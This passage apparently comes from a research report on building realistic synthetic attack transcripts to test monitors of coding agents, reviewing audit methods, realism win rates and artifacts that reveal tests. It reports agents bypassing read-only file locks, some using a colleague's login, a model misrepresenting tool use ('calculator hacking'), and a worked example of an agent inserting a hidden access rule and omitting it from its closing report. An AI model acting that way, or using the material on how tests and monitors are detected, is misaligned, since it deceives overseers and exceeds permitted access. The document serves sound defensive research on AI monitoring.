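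Another check is to train a classifier on metadata alone: the number and length of messages, the time between them, the order of tool calls, the format of identification numbers and the names of data fields. On 300 new attacks and 300 new harmlessly edited sessions, a classifier with no useful information would score between about 46% and 54%. A score of 65% would mean that the metadata is correlated with the label. Some attacks need extra steps, so the cause might be legitimate, and developers have to find out which features the classifier used.

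Developers can also train a classifier on only the part of each session before the attack, just as classifiers in natural language inference have been trained on only the hypotheses. If the classifier can predict that an attack will follow, the scenario or the simulated user's messages may contain clues to the label.

An even simpler check is to list, for every field, the values that occur only in attacks or only in harmless sessions. With hundreds of fields, some will differ by chance, so developers should confirm each finding on a new batch. Mahoney and Chan, for example, chose promising bytes using the first two weeks of data and tested them on the rest.

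All these checks should use the exact text the monitor receives. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests, since a viewer may hide tags or other metadata.

A script can find many inconsistent file states by replaying the recorded edits in order and comparing the result with every later listing, file display and test report. In the storage example, it would detect that the final display of changes lacks the inserted rule. Developers should also run the script on real sessions, which can contain discrepancies because people and other programs sometimes change files while an agent is working. A synthetic set with no discrepancies could therefore be too clean.

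When a check finds a cue, it is usually better to fix the pipeline and regenerate the transcripts than to delete the ones containing the cue, because deletion can turn the cue into a sign of the opposite label. If a red team used a classifier to select or revise its attacks, it also needs a different, preferably stronger classifier to test the result, and it should repeat the test whenever it adopts a stronger monitor.

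## Building synthetic attacks on real sessions and real tools

A generator leaves fewer traces for checks to find if it has less to invent. Suppose each tool result it invents has a 1% chance of containing a visible mistake, independently of the others. A session with 100 invented results then has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a session with three has a 3% chance. A red team can therefore avoid many of these mistakes by keeping real material and using the generator only for the few steps that the attack needs.

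Nearly all the evidence comes from automated audits, in which the target is free to behave well or badly. The table lists the main methods roughly in order of how much real material they keep.

| Method | System prompt and tool definitions | Code | User's messages | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit from scratch | Invented | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Imitated agent software | Close copy | Invented | Invented | Invented |
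| Library of real resources | Real or adapted | Real excerpts | Invented | Invented |
| Real agent software | Real | Invented | Invented | Invented |
| Continued session | Reconstructed | Real until the cut | Real until the cut | Real until the cut |
| Regenerated reply | Real or nearly so | Real | Real | Real before the reply, then simulated from real records |

### Real prompts, code and agent software

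A coding agent consists of a model and a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies the system prompt, defines the tools and passes their results back to the model. Souly and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and worked out its tools, its pattern of requests and how it manages a long context. They then gave Petri a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools based on what they found. Petri's auditor no longer had to design tools, but it still invented the user and every tool result.

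To test the environment separately from the task, the researchers had a model summarize the task in each of the Institute's own Claude Code sessions, then ran those tasks through the new scaffold. Judge models saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick which was the evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. That accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.13 between real and simulated sessions, but the true distance could be much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, while each judge produced the simulated ones it saw, so differences between the models that wrote the sessions may also have affected the answers.

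The scaffold also made the sabotage scenarios less test-like. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sessions made with the scaffold to those from ordinary Petri, it picked the ordinary Petri version as more test-like 74% of the time. But every judge still found the sabotage sessions made with the scaffold more test-like than real use.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. An index matched these resources to common situations, so the auditor could find a suitable one and copy or adapt it. Across five reward-hacking scenarios with ten audits each, the average realism win rate against real Claude Code sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Giving the auditor only the prompts and tool definitions also helped substantially.

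Some of the codebases suited the scenarios unusually well. For example, an audit about plotting code had a codebase with a real bug from a plotting library. When the available codebases were only loosely related to the scenario, the win rate was slightly lower, and the auditor more often ignored them and invented its own. A red team should therefore check that its generator used the material it was given.

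Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real messages from users in unusual or vulnerable situations and asked it to write similar ones for audits of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The new messages were not substantially more realistic than its earlier ones. This suggests that real material helps mainly when the generator copies it rather than using it as inspiration. Real resources also did little to make the shutdown scenario more realistic, where the task itself was the main problem.

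Ahlqvist and colleagues switched from an imitated harness to a real one. Their method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside software such as Claude Code and intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model. The target receives the same system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders as in ordinary use, but the auditor still makes up the tool results. They tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions, with the same comparison sessions and choice of judges as in their other audits.

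| Target | Harness | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. DISH also didn't reduce how often targets remarked that they might be in a test.

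The scenarios may explain part of the low win rates, because most involved rare, high-stakes situations such as a chance for the model to copy itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also tried DISH in their experiment that recreated real sessions from the first message. DISH raised the win rate by 6 to 16 points on three of four targets, using 50 ordinary tasks with each session cut before the user's second message. But the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, even with whichever worked better, DISH or a separate method for revising the auditor's drafts. The distance was at least 0.37 by the formula for pairwise comparisons.

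In the audits that used DISH, the harness and the only user message were real, so the invented tool results and code probably account for much of the remaining difference. The Institute's near-chance result on ordinary tasks came from older judges. Newer judges seem to detect more, although the two studies also used different sessions and prompts.

### Continuing a real session

A red team can avoid inventing most of an attack example by starting from a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes a five-step pipeline.

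1. The researchers convert real coding sessions to a common format.
2. They write a seed instruction that names one behaviour and the situation that makes it possible. In one, the agent needs to edit a file and finds that it is read-only.
3. A model reads the session and the seed instruction, ranks the points between turns where the session could naturally branch off, and picks the best. The researchers keep everything before that point.
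4. The auditor continues the session as the user and the tools, and the target acts as the agent, for at most three exchanges.
5. Judges read the whole transcript but score only what the target did after the cut.

The sessions came from SWE-Chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions. The researchers chose 100 sessions from 41 software projects, with no more than four per project, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single project. They ran each session with every combination of three targets and three seed instructions, for a total of 900 audits.

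The continuations won 42% of comparisons with real sessions, and their source sessions won 43%. A control group of 90 audits, built from scratch with the same seed instructions and the same style of auditor prompt, won only 29%, so the real openings seem to have raised the win rate by about 13 points. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might have told all the audits apart from real sessions more easily.

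The judge also saw the real opening of every continuation. The 100 source sessions had a median of eight turns, and the auditor added at most three exchanges, so much of each transcript was real. The win rate therefore doesn't show whether the invented endings would have passed as real on their own. Output from one target, Kimi K3, suggests that some endings would not have. It included speculation that the locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism" and a comment that a version identifier invented by the auditor looked like a "fake mocked value".

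Other parts of these audits were artificial too. SWE-Chat doesn't include the original system prompts, so the researchers wrote a short replacement. The auditor had no access to the real code, although the collection records the state of each project. All the openings came from Claude Code, and none of the targets was a Claude model, so a different model wrote the agent's turns after the cut. The researchers didn't measure whether the targets detected the change. A red team can avoid it by starting from the policy model's own sessions.

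LURE (live-usage replay evaluations), by Ivanov and Africa (2026), requires even less invented material. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, it replays a real agent session and appends one evaluation prompt, and its realism approaches that of genuine conversations. However, one added request can't reveal behaviour that takes several turns to develop. The continuation study presents the ability to reveal such behaviour as an advantage of its own method.

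Both methods put the staged part last. If a red team added staged endings only to its attack sessions, a monitor trained on them could learn to flag a change of direction near the end. Adding ordinary requests at the end of harmless sessions would remove that cue.

### Regenerating the next reply

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on real conversations, so nobody had to invent a scenario or a user. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and kept each conversation up to that message. A model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders counted the known kinds to predict how common they would be after release. Once the model was in use, the researchers ran the same graders on its real traffic and compared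 the results.

In a test of realism, GPT-5.2 regenerated replies in conversations from the period when it was in use, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified the finished conversations. The copies labelled 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of about 300,000 real ones. They also labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard evaluations as evaluations, often because of obvious format features, such as an exam-style question. The real conversations they misclassified mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

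This is strong evidence that the simulated conversations didn't look like standard tests, but weaker evidence that they were indistinguishable from real ones, because the judges were asked to spot an evaluation, not to tell whether the last reply had been regenerated.

A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. A red team that relied on a similar simulation could collect too few examples of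 a common failure.

### Tool results from real records

A coding agent's sessions depend more on outside systems than ChatGPT conversations do. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the correct result of each call depends on the earlier ones. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the simulation was meant to predict. A red team has the same problem, since running a real attack would do real harm.

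Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, and gave it four kinds of real material:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded result when the new agent made the same call
- the project's code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where it could actually run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

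They tested the simulator on OpenAI employees' internal Codex sessions. A judge saw the shared beginning of a session and two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds. Each kind seemed to help by itself, and the benefits seemed to add up.

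This is a harder test than the one for continuation audits, because the judge could compare two endings to the same session. GPT-5.4 wrote the real endings and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones, and the judge also failed to exploit that difference. But the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might find differences it missed, even though the researchers tried to strengthen the judge's prompt as they improved the simulator over eight rounds. The sessions also came only from employees whose full code state was available, which is the easiest case for a simulator.

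In the storage example, a container would prevent the kind of inconsistency caused by editing a finished transcript. The red team would restore the configuration files, make the harmful edit at the chosen point, and run every later command on the altered files. The final display of changes would then include the new access rule because the rule would be in the files.

### What carries over to synthetic attacks

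Apart from some mild overreach, none of these methods reliably produces an attack, because the target models were free to behave well and mostly did. Souly and colleagues found no clear sabotage by any of the four models they tested, and all the flagged cases they reviewed were false alarms. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, measured sabotage fell to near zero when researchers working on Gram, a similar audit framework for Google's Gemini agents, made the environments more realistic and used fewer nudges to misbehave.

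Running more simulations doesn't solve this. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If serious attacks were as rare as the incidents in Anthropic's search, about one in 120 million transcripts, a red team would need around 36 billion simulated sessions to collect 300 attacks.

For serious harms, then, the red team has to write the harmful act itself or instruct a model to commit it. The realism that these studies measured probably doesn't extend to that act, though none of them tested this. A red team could take a real storage session with its real user, files and forty edits, but the policy model still would not have chosen to write the harmful access rule. The red team would have decided how harmful to make the rule and where to put it. Real material therefore removes artifacts in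 the user's messages, the tools and the setting, but the attack can still be too obvious, too similar to the others in the set, or visibly written by another author.

A realism score for the whole transcript would barely reflect a mismatch between the inserted lines and the policy model's work around them. If 2 of 200 messages are synthetic, the judge's impression comes almost entirely from the other 198.

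Mild overreach is a partial exception, because models do it without instructions when they get the chance. In the continuation audits, the targets tried to get around the file lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, but they used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100. Some targets may have taken the lock for a fault to repair, so the researchers repeated that test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions.

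The auditor staged the opportunity for these acts but nobody scripted them, so they resemble genuine misbehaviour much more closely than an inserted attack does. A developer could use them to test whether a monitor catches small violations. The method still sacrifices some realism or yield. The auditor had instructions not to draw attention to the colleague's login, and in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it.

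For more serious harms, a red team could make the harmful edit itself in the restored project, present it as the policy model's own work, and let the model finish the session under its ordinary instructions. The model would then produce the remaining edits and the closing report. According to the continuation study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have already had models continue synthetic sabotage sessions.

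The policy model may detect the new access rule and remove it, or mention it in the report. The session would then no longer contain a concealed attack. Keeping only the sessions in which the model did neither would favour edits that the model misses, and a monitor based on the same model may miss them too.

Developers can measure how much the scripted act reduces realism by giving one real session several endings. Suppose the same pipeline writes a harmless ending and a harmful one from the same point, and a judge compares each with the real ending. If the judge finds the harmless endings more realistic than the real ones 48% of the time and the harmful endings only 20%, the simulated tools are probably not the main problem. The gap would still reflect both how the red team wrote the attack and the judge's tendency to treat any harm as a sign of a test. Separating those effects would again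 require genuine attacks.

### Privacy, access and old sessions

Real sessions contain private information, and protecting it changes the sample. For OpenAI's ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and automatically removed identifying details. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. A monitor for coding agents has to work on some of the traffic these exclusions remove.

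Removing private details can leave placeholders where names and account numbers used to be. If only the attack sessions have placeholders, a monitor could use them to tell attacks from harmless sessions, so the red team should take both groups from the same cleaned collection. Sharing the finished test is also difficult, because every attack contains somebody's messages and code. Ahlqvist and colleagues published their WildChat comparison set but not their Claude Code sessions, which donors had given for internal use only.

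Researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on public collections. SWE-Chat has 5,851 sessions from 205 public software projects, but the continuation study was left with only 716 after selecting English-language Claude Code sessions with entirely agent-written code and no known misbehaviour, and setting some aside for comparison. Public projects are also a poor substitute for a company's access rules and customer records. A monitor may also have been trained on a public session or its code, in which case it might recognize the original and detect what the red team changed.

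Public chats carried useful information in OpenAI's tests. When Williams and colleagues started from 100,000 WildChat conversations, their predictions of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent traffic. They caution that public data for agents would need its own validation.

Sessions also go out of date. The WildChat conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the assistant's earlier turns don't read like a current model's. An old coding session can mention discontinued software versions or lack tools that current agents have. A monitor could take such details as signs of a test, especially if the harmless sessions in the same test are recent.

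Over short periods, the accuracy of the environment mattered more than the age of the conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect environment would have cut their largest error for GPT-5.4 from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold, even with conversations from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use. But for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's period of use than between two consecutive models. Changes to system prompts may explain some of that variation, but it is still a reason to use the most recent sessions available. Neither result covers a larger change, such as giving agents a new kind of tool, because no earlier session would show how the policy model uses it.

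## Choosing the author and revising the drafts

A red team that starts from a real session and real tools must still invent the harmful act and what the agent writes about it. In the storage example, someone has to write the access rule, the message that accompanies the edit, and the final report that omits the rule. The author's habits will leave traces in this text, and revision can remove only some of them.

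### Four possible authors

| Author | Likely signature | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Human wording inside a model's session | Slow, and a small team repeats its own ideas |
| Another model | That model's word choice, layout and emphasis | May refuse |
| A fine-tuned relative of the policy model | Faint differences from the policy model, plus the style of the training examples | Needs access to the weights and attacks to train on |
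| The policy model itself | Effects of the instruction to attack | May refuse, or write weak attacks on purpose |

A person can reasonably write a short change, because detectors can hardly attribute two lines of configuration to any particular author. A closing report of several paragraphs contains more evidence of who wrote it, so the red team would do better to have the policy model write it.

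Another model is the easiest author to arrange, but its writing is easy to recognize in longer passages. A fine-tuned relative of the policy model can be much closer to it in style, as Modarres and colleagues found with models lightly fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Training on attacks might change the style more, especially if another company's model wrote the training examples, because a model picks up the style of the text it learns from.

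Models refuse some kinds of attack more often than others. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two models rate 893 audit transcripts for features such as pressure and overt harm. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about hacking or about chemical, biological and similar weapons, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Rating an attack is a milder request than writing one, so a generator that refuses in the same areas would probably leave larger gaps there. If the red team fills those gaps with a second, more compliant generator, every hacking attack will have a different author from the rest of the set. The team can partly avoid this by using each generator for every kind of attack it will write.

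### Why an attack written on request may read differently

An attack that the policy model writes on request may still differ from one it would produce unprompted. In the persona experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey, Llama's entropy rose slightly when it wrote and read as the same non-assistant character, and rose more when it wrote as one character and read as another.

A policy model asked to write as a saboteur also differs in character from a copy that reads as the ordinary assistant. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, which tested personas such as a pirate, because a saboteur who wants to stay hidden has to sound like the ordinary assistant. Nobody has measured this effect for attacks, and higher entropy doesn't mean that a monitor would notice anything.

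The request also affects what the model writes. If the red team asks for a rule that lets an outsider in, the policy model will tend to write that rule and little else. A genuine attack might start with a failing test and include several abandoned attempts. Sonwane and colleagues found a similar difference in ordinary bugs. Changes containing an agent's accidental bugs were about ten times as long as those containing its deliberate ones.

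Giving the policy model an opportunity to misbehave, instead of instructing it to, would avoid these effects, but Wang and colleagues note that serious misconduct is difficult to obtain that way.

### Showing the writer examples

A writer can imitate the policy model more closely if it has samples to copy. Wang and colleagues tested this in a variant of their experiment on questions of taste. They asked a model to write the text they would insert into its turns, and gave it five of its ordinary answers to other questions as samples.

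With the examples, the share of insertions that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged fell from 34% to 6% at the start of its reasoning, from 35% to 0% at the start of its answer, and from 9% to 0% in an earlier turn. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 89% to 4% in reasoning and from 66% to 3% at the start of the answer. The models also followed the inserted text somewhat more often.

Adding examples reduced explicit detection more than any other change of author or prompt in these experiments, and it takes little effort. The reduction also confirms that text a model writes on request differs from its ordinary text, since otherwise the examples would not have helped. However, the passages were short and harmless, and the test used the basic question. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it caught far more of the insertions written without examples, but the experiment with examples didn't include that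 condition.

For the storage attack, the red team could show the policy model five closing reports that the model wrote in harmless sessions, then ask it for one that omits the access rule. The examples would show the usual length, layout and tone, but not how the model words a report when it has something to leave out, because harmless sessions contain no such reports.

Wang and colleagues used the same five examples for every insertion of a given kind. A red team that did this for 300 attacks might get 300 reports with the same opening, so it should draw new examples for each attack.

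### Realistic messages in unrealistic audits

Chat models have more trouble imitating real people than imitating themselves. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked for a better author for the simulated user's messages. The researchers took the opening messages of real chatbot conversations from WildChat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describe each one. They then either trained base models further on pairs of descriptions and real messages or put a long list of these pairs in the prompt. The base models had to write messages that matched new descriptions.

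Claude Opus 4.5 then saw each generated message beside the real one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the base models' messages for real ones much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5's, even though one version of the Haiku baseline also had many examples to copy. A base model has had no chat training, so it has less of an assistant's style to suppress. All the generators did worse on 45 requests to a coding agent, which their WildChat examples did not represent well. The researchers also tried training a generator against a classifier that was learning to detect its output, but the training was unstable and they soon gave up.

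Next, they gave one of the base models to Petri's auditor as a tool for writing user messages. They ran ten audits for each of five sycophancy scenarios and compared them with real conversations in which the user was in a vulnerable or unusual situation. When the judge saw only the first message, the realism win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the audits from real conversations. When the judge saw the whole audit, the win rate didn't improve.

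The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of audits, down from 21%. But it still cited the harmful subject and what the researchers call a "clean narrative arc", in which a user in crisis describes events in a neat order and escalates step by step. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harm but rarely the narrative. The tidy plot therefore seems to be an artifact of the audits, whereas the judge treats harm as a sign of a test even in real conversations.

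A synthetic attack could have the same problem. Each of the agent's messages might read exactly like the policy model's, while the session moves too directly from the request to the harmful edit. Rewording the messages can't correct that, so someone has to plan or revise the whole attack.

### Blocking implausible steps

Petri 2.0 has a realism filter, a second model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. If an action seems too implausible, the filter sends it back for rewriting. Anthropic built this classifier to remove avoidable signs of a test, such as obviously planted temptations, while keeping what the scenario needs.

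Anthropic tested the filter and a manual revision of the seed instructions with ten target models, two auditors and three judges. The revision added more specific names and places, removed explicit statements that oversight was lacking, and made opportunities for misbehaviour appear later and less obviously. For the Claude models, the filter alone reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so the combined one would bring a rate of 20% down to about 11%.

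These figures cover only the suspicion that models stated. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much. The filter also did little to raise the realism win rate in at least one later test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues audited GPT-5.5 on coding tasks with the filter, the rate stayed at or below 1%.

This kind of filter enforces only a minimum standard. A barely plausible action will pass, and nothing then pushes the auditor to improve it.

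### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced the minimum standard with a competition between drafts, which they call critique refinement. Suppose the agent searches for files that mention a storage folder, and the auditor has to invent the result.

1. The auditor drafts a result that lists exactly the three relevant files.
2. A copy of the target model reads the session so far and the draft, and suggests how to make it look more like real use. It might say that a real search would also find old backups and test data.
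3. The auditor writes a new draft that includes them.
4. Another copy of the target sees both versions and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner goes into the next round.

The main version starts with four separate drafts, puts each through two rounds of criticism, rewriting and comparison, and then compares the four winners in pairs to choose one. The target under audit receives only that final draft. Each action takes 31 calls instead of one: 4 for the first drafts, 24 for the two rounds, and 3 for the final comparisons.

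The next table gives realism win rates on 149 scenarios, with each target's own model as the judge. The bounds on the total variation distance D are calculated from these win rates with the formula for pairwise comparisons.

| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Bound on D before | Bound on D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
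| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The bounds include differences in subject, because the real sessions were chats and coding work unrelated to the scenarios. If a bound drops after revision, the judge detected less of the distance, but the distance itself may not have shrunk.

Repeated criticism helped much more than extra drafts. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds of criticism on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each criticism identifies a specific flaw to fix in the next draft, whereas extra drafts from the same auditor tend to repeat its habits.

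The method uses a lot of compute when the auditor invents everything. To match it, the researchers had to let an ordinary audit run for 235 turns instead of 30. They suggest revising only the most important turns, or stopping once a draft is realistic enough, but tested neither. Even without these changes, a red team could avoid most of the compute by starting from a real session. If the attack needs three invented steps, the full procedure takes 93 calls, compared with 3,100 for a session with 100 invented steps.

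Critique refinement revises the auditor's user messages and tool results, while the target still produces its own behaviour. To apply it to a synthetic attack, a red team would also have to revise what the agent supposedly wrote. No experiment here tested that, and it could introduce a new artifact. In the experiment on questions of taste, rephrasing by another model made Claude models more likely to recognize text as foreign. The policy model should therefore write the final version of its own turns, ideally with examples of its ordinary work in its context.

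### Drafts that fool only one judge

A draft chosen because one judge prefers it may not seem more realistic to other judges. SWAG had a similar problem when it was built using four simple classifiers, because BERT easily recognized generated endings that had passed all four.

The 235-turn audits show how large this kind of error can be. The auditor could go back and try another course, so each audit typically contained five to nine branches. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared all the branches with real sessions and picked the most realistic one from each audit. They then scored the chosen branches twice, once on the comparisons used to choose them and once on comparisons they had held back.

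| Target | Ordinary audit | Best branch, same comparisons | Best branch, held-back comparisons | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

For Opus 4.8, picking the best branch seemed to more than double the win rate, but the gain disappeared on the held-back comparisons, so the apparent winners had mostly been lucky. A red team will overstate its success in the same way if it generates many attacks, keeps the ones a judge rates most realistic, and reports those same ratings.

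Holding back real sessions doesn't help if the judge is biased. In critique refinement, copies of one model write the criticism, choose the drafts and then measure the win rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore swapped the final judges for their coding audits, so that GPT-5.5 judged Opus 4.8's audits and vice versa. The revised audits still won more often than the unrevised ones, although the size of the gain changed. This is good evidence against the simplest objection, that the revisions only suit the model that guided them. But it covers only two judges, both chat models that may overlook the same things.

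One of the researchers also rated by hand how clearly the target had said it was being tested, usually without knowing whether the audit had been revised. Across 52 pairs of audits, the rating was lower for the revised version in 31, higher in 4 and equal in 17. The researcher rated only transcripts that at least one judge model had flagged, and the rest were counted as showing no suspicion.

Pairwise selection can also favor a draft that does no better against real sessions. Ahlqvist and colleagues found this when they compared ordinary audits of Claude Opus 4.7 with audits run inside real agent software. In side-by-side comparisons, the judge preferred the audits run in agent software 59% of the time. Against real sessions, however, those audits won 13.6% of comparisons and the ordinary audits won 15.8%. That gap is small, but a red team should still compare its finished attacks with real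 sessions and not rely on how many rounds a draft has won.

The final judge should also be at least as strong as the critic, come from a different company if possible, and play no part in writing or choosing the drafts. The monitor under test is a poor choice of critic because, if it has aims of its own, it could approve drafts that contain a cue it can later use to recognize tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised a similar possibility for the target in their audits but saw no sign of it.

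### Realism bought by weakening the attack

The easiest way to make a synthetic attack look like ordinary work is to remove the harmful behavior. Suppose a set of 100 synthetic attacks has a win rate of 10%. After revision, 70 are still attacks and win 12% of their comparisons, while the other 30 have become harmless sessions and win 45%. The overall win rate rises to 22%, although the sessions that are still attacks win only 12%.

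Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how faithfully each audit carried out its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 under critique refinement, and a few of the revised audits consisted of routine work until the turns ran out. The score fell less for the other three targets. Anthropic saw a related effect after its own changes, when some models took fewer drastic actions because they no longer detected the temptation among the surrounding ordinary material.

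The problem in the GPT-5.5 audits came from the criticisms. On the ten scenarios that had lost the most fidelity, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Fidelity recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticisms, but not when it was the target or chose between drafts. GPT-5.5 had mentioned the scenario's specific aim in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to help improve high-stakes actions, which left those parts of the scenario unchanged.

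To test whether the realism gains depended on such losses, Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at scenarios where fidelity fell by at most half a point out of ten. The win rate still rose for all four targets. They applied a stricter filter to an earlier version of the method, which used 11 rounds of revision, keeping only scenarios where the revised audit was at least as faithful as the original.

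| Target | All scenarios | Scenarios with no loss of fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% to 83% | 69% to 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% to 35% | 13% to 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% to 11% | 5% to 14% |

The gains are nearly the same, so most of the improvement did not come from abandoning the scenario. But for Opus 4.7, only about 40 of roughly 150 scenarios met the stricter condition, so a red team that discarded the rest would lose most of its attacks.

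Harmless tasks provide independent evidence on revision, because they contain no attack that revising could weaken. When the auditor recreated 50 real coding sessions from their first messages, four rounds of revision raised the win rate against the original sessions by 11 to 26 percentage points for the four target models. Against all 50 real sessions instead of only the matching one, Opus 4.8's win rate rose from 14% to 27%, but Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 31% to 33%.

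Equal fidelity is not enough for a monitor's test set, because the fidelity score measures how well the auditor attempted the scenario, not how much harm the agent did. The researchers also had no human ratings to check the score against. A red team needs to confirm that each revised attack still works, for example by logging in as the outside account, and that it is as severe as before. It should then compare the realism of the same attacks before and after revision, and report separately how many failed the check. Fewer should fail if the critic also sees the attack's purpose and a list of elements that must stay.

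### What revision leaves on strong models

Revised audits of the strongest models remain easy to tell from real use. At rates of 6% or 7%, a judge still identifies the audit in more than nine comparisons out of ten. Judges tend to treat harmful content as a sign of a test, which explains some of this but not all of it, because the rates are also low on harmless coding tasks.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested makes revision look much more successful than the win rate does. In the version with 11 rounds, the score for such remarks fell from 0.19 to below 0.01 for Opus 4.7, while its win rate reached only 11%. A red team that relied on the remarks would conclude that it had solved the problem. Revision may remove whatever prompts a model to comment before it removes everything that a model can detect when asked.

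Combining methods helps somewhat. On coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues got the highest win rate for every target by both revising the auditor's actions and running the target inside real agent software. For GPT-5.5, the combination reached 9%, compared with 3% for the real software alone. On the recreated harmless sessions, the combination was not consistently better than the best single method. More rounds of revision would probably raise the rates further, but they would also cost more and cause more drift from the intended scenario.
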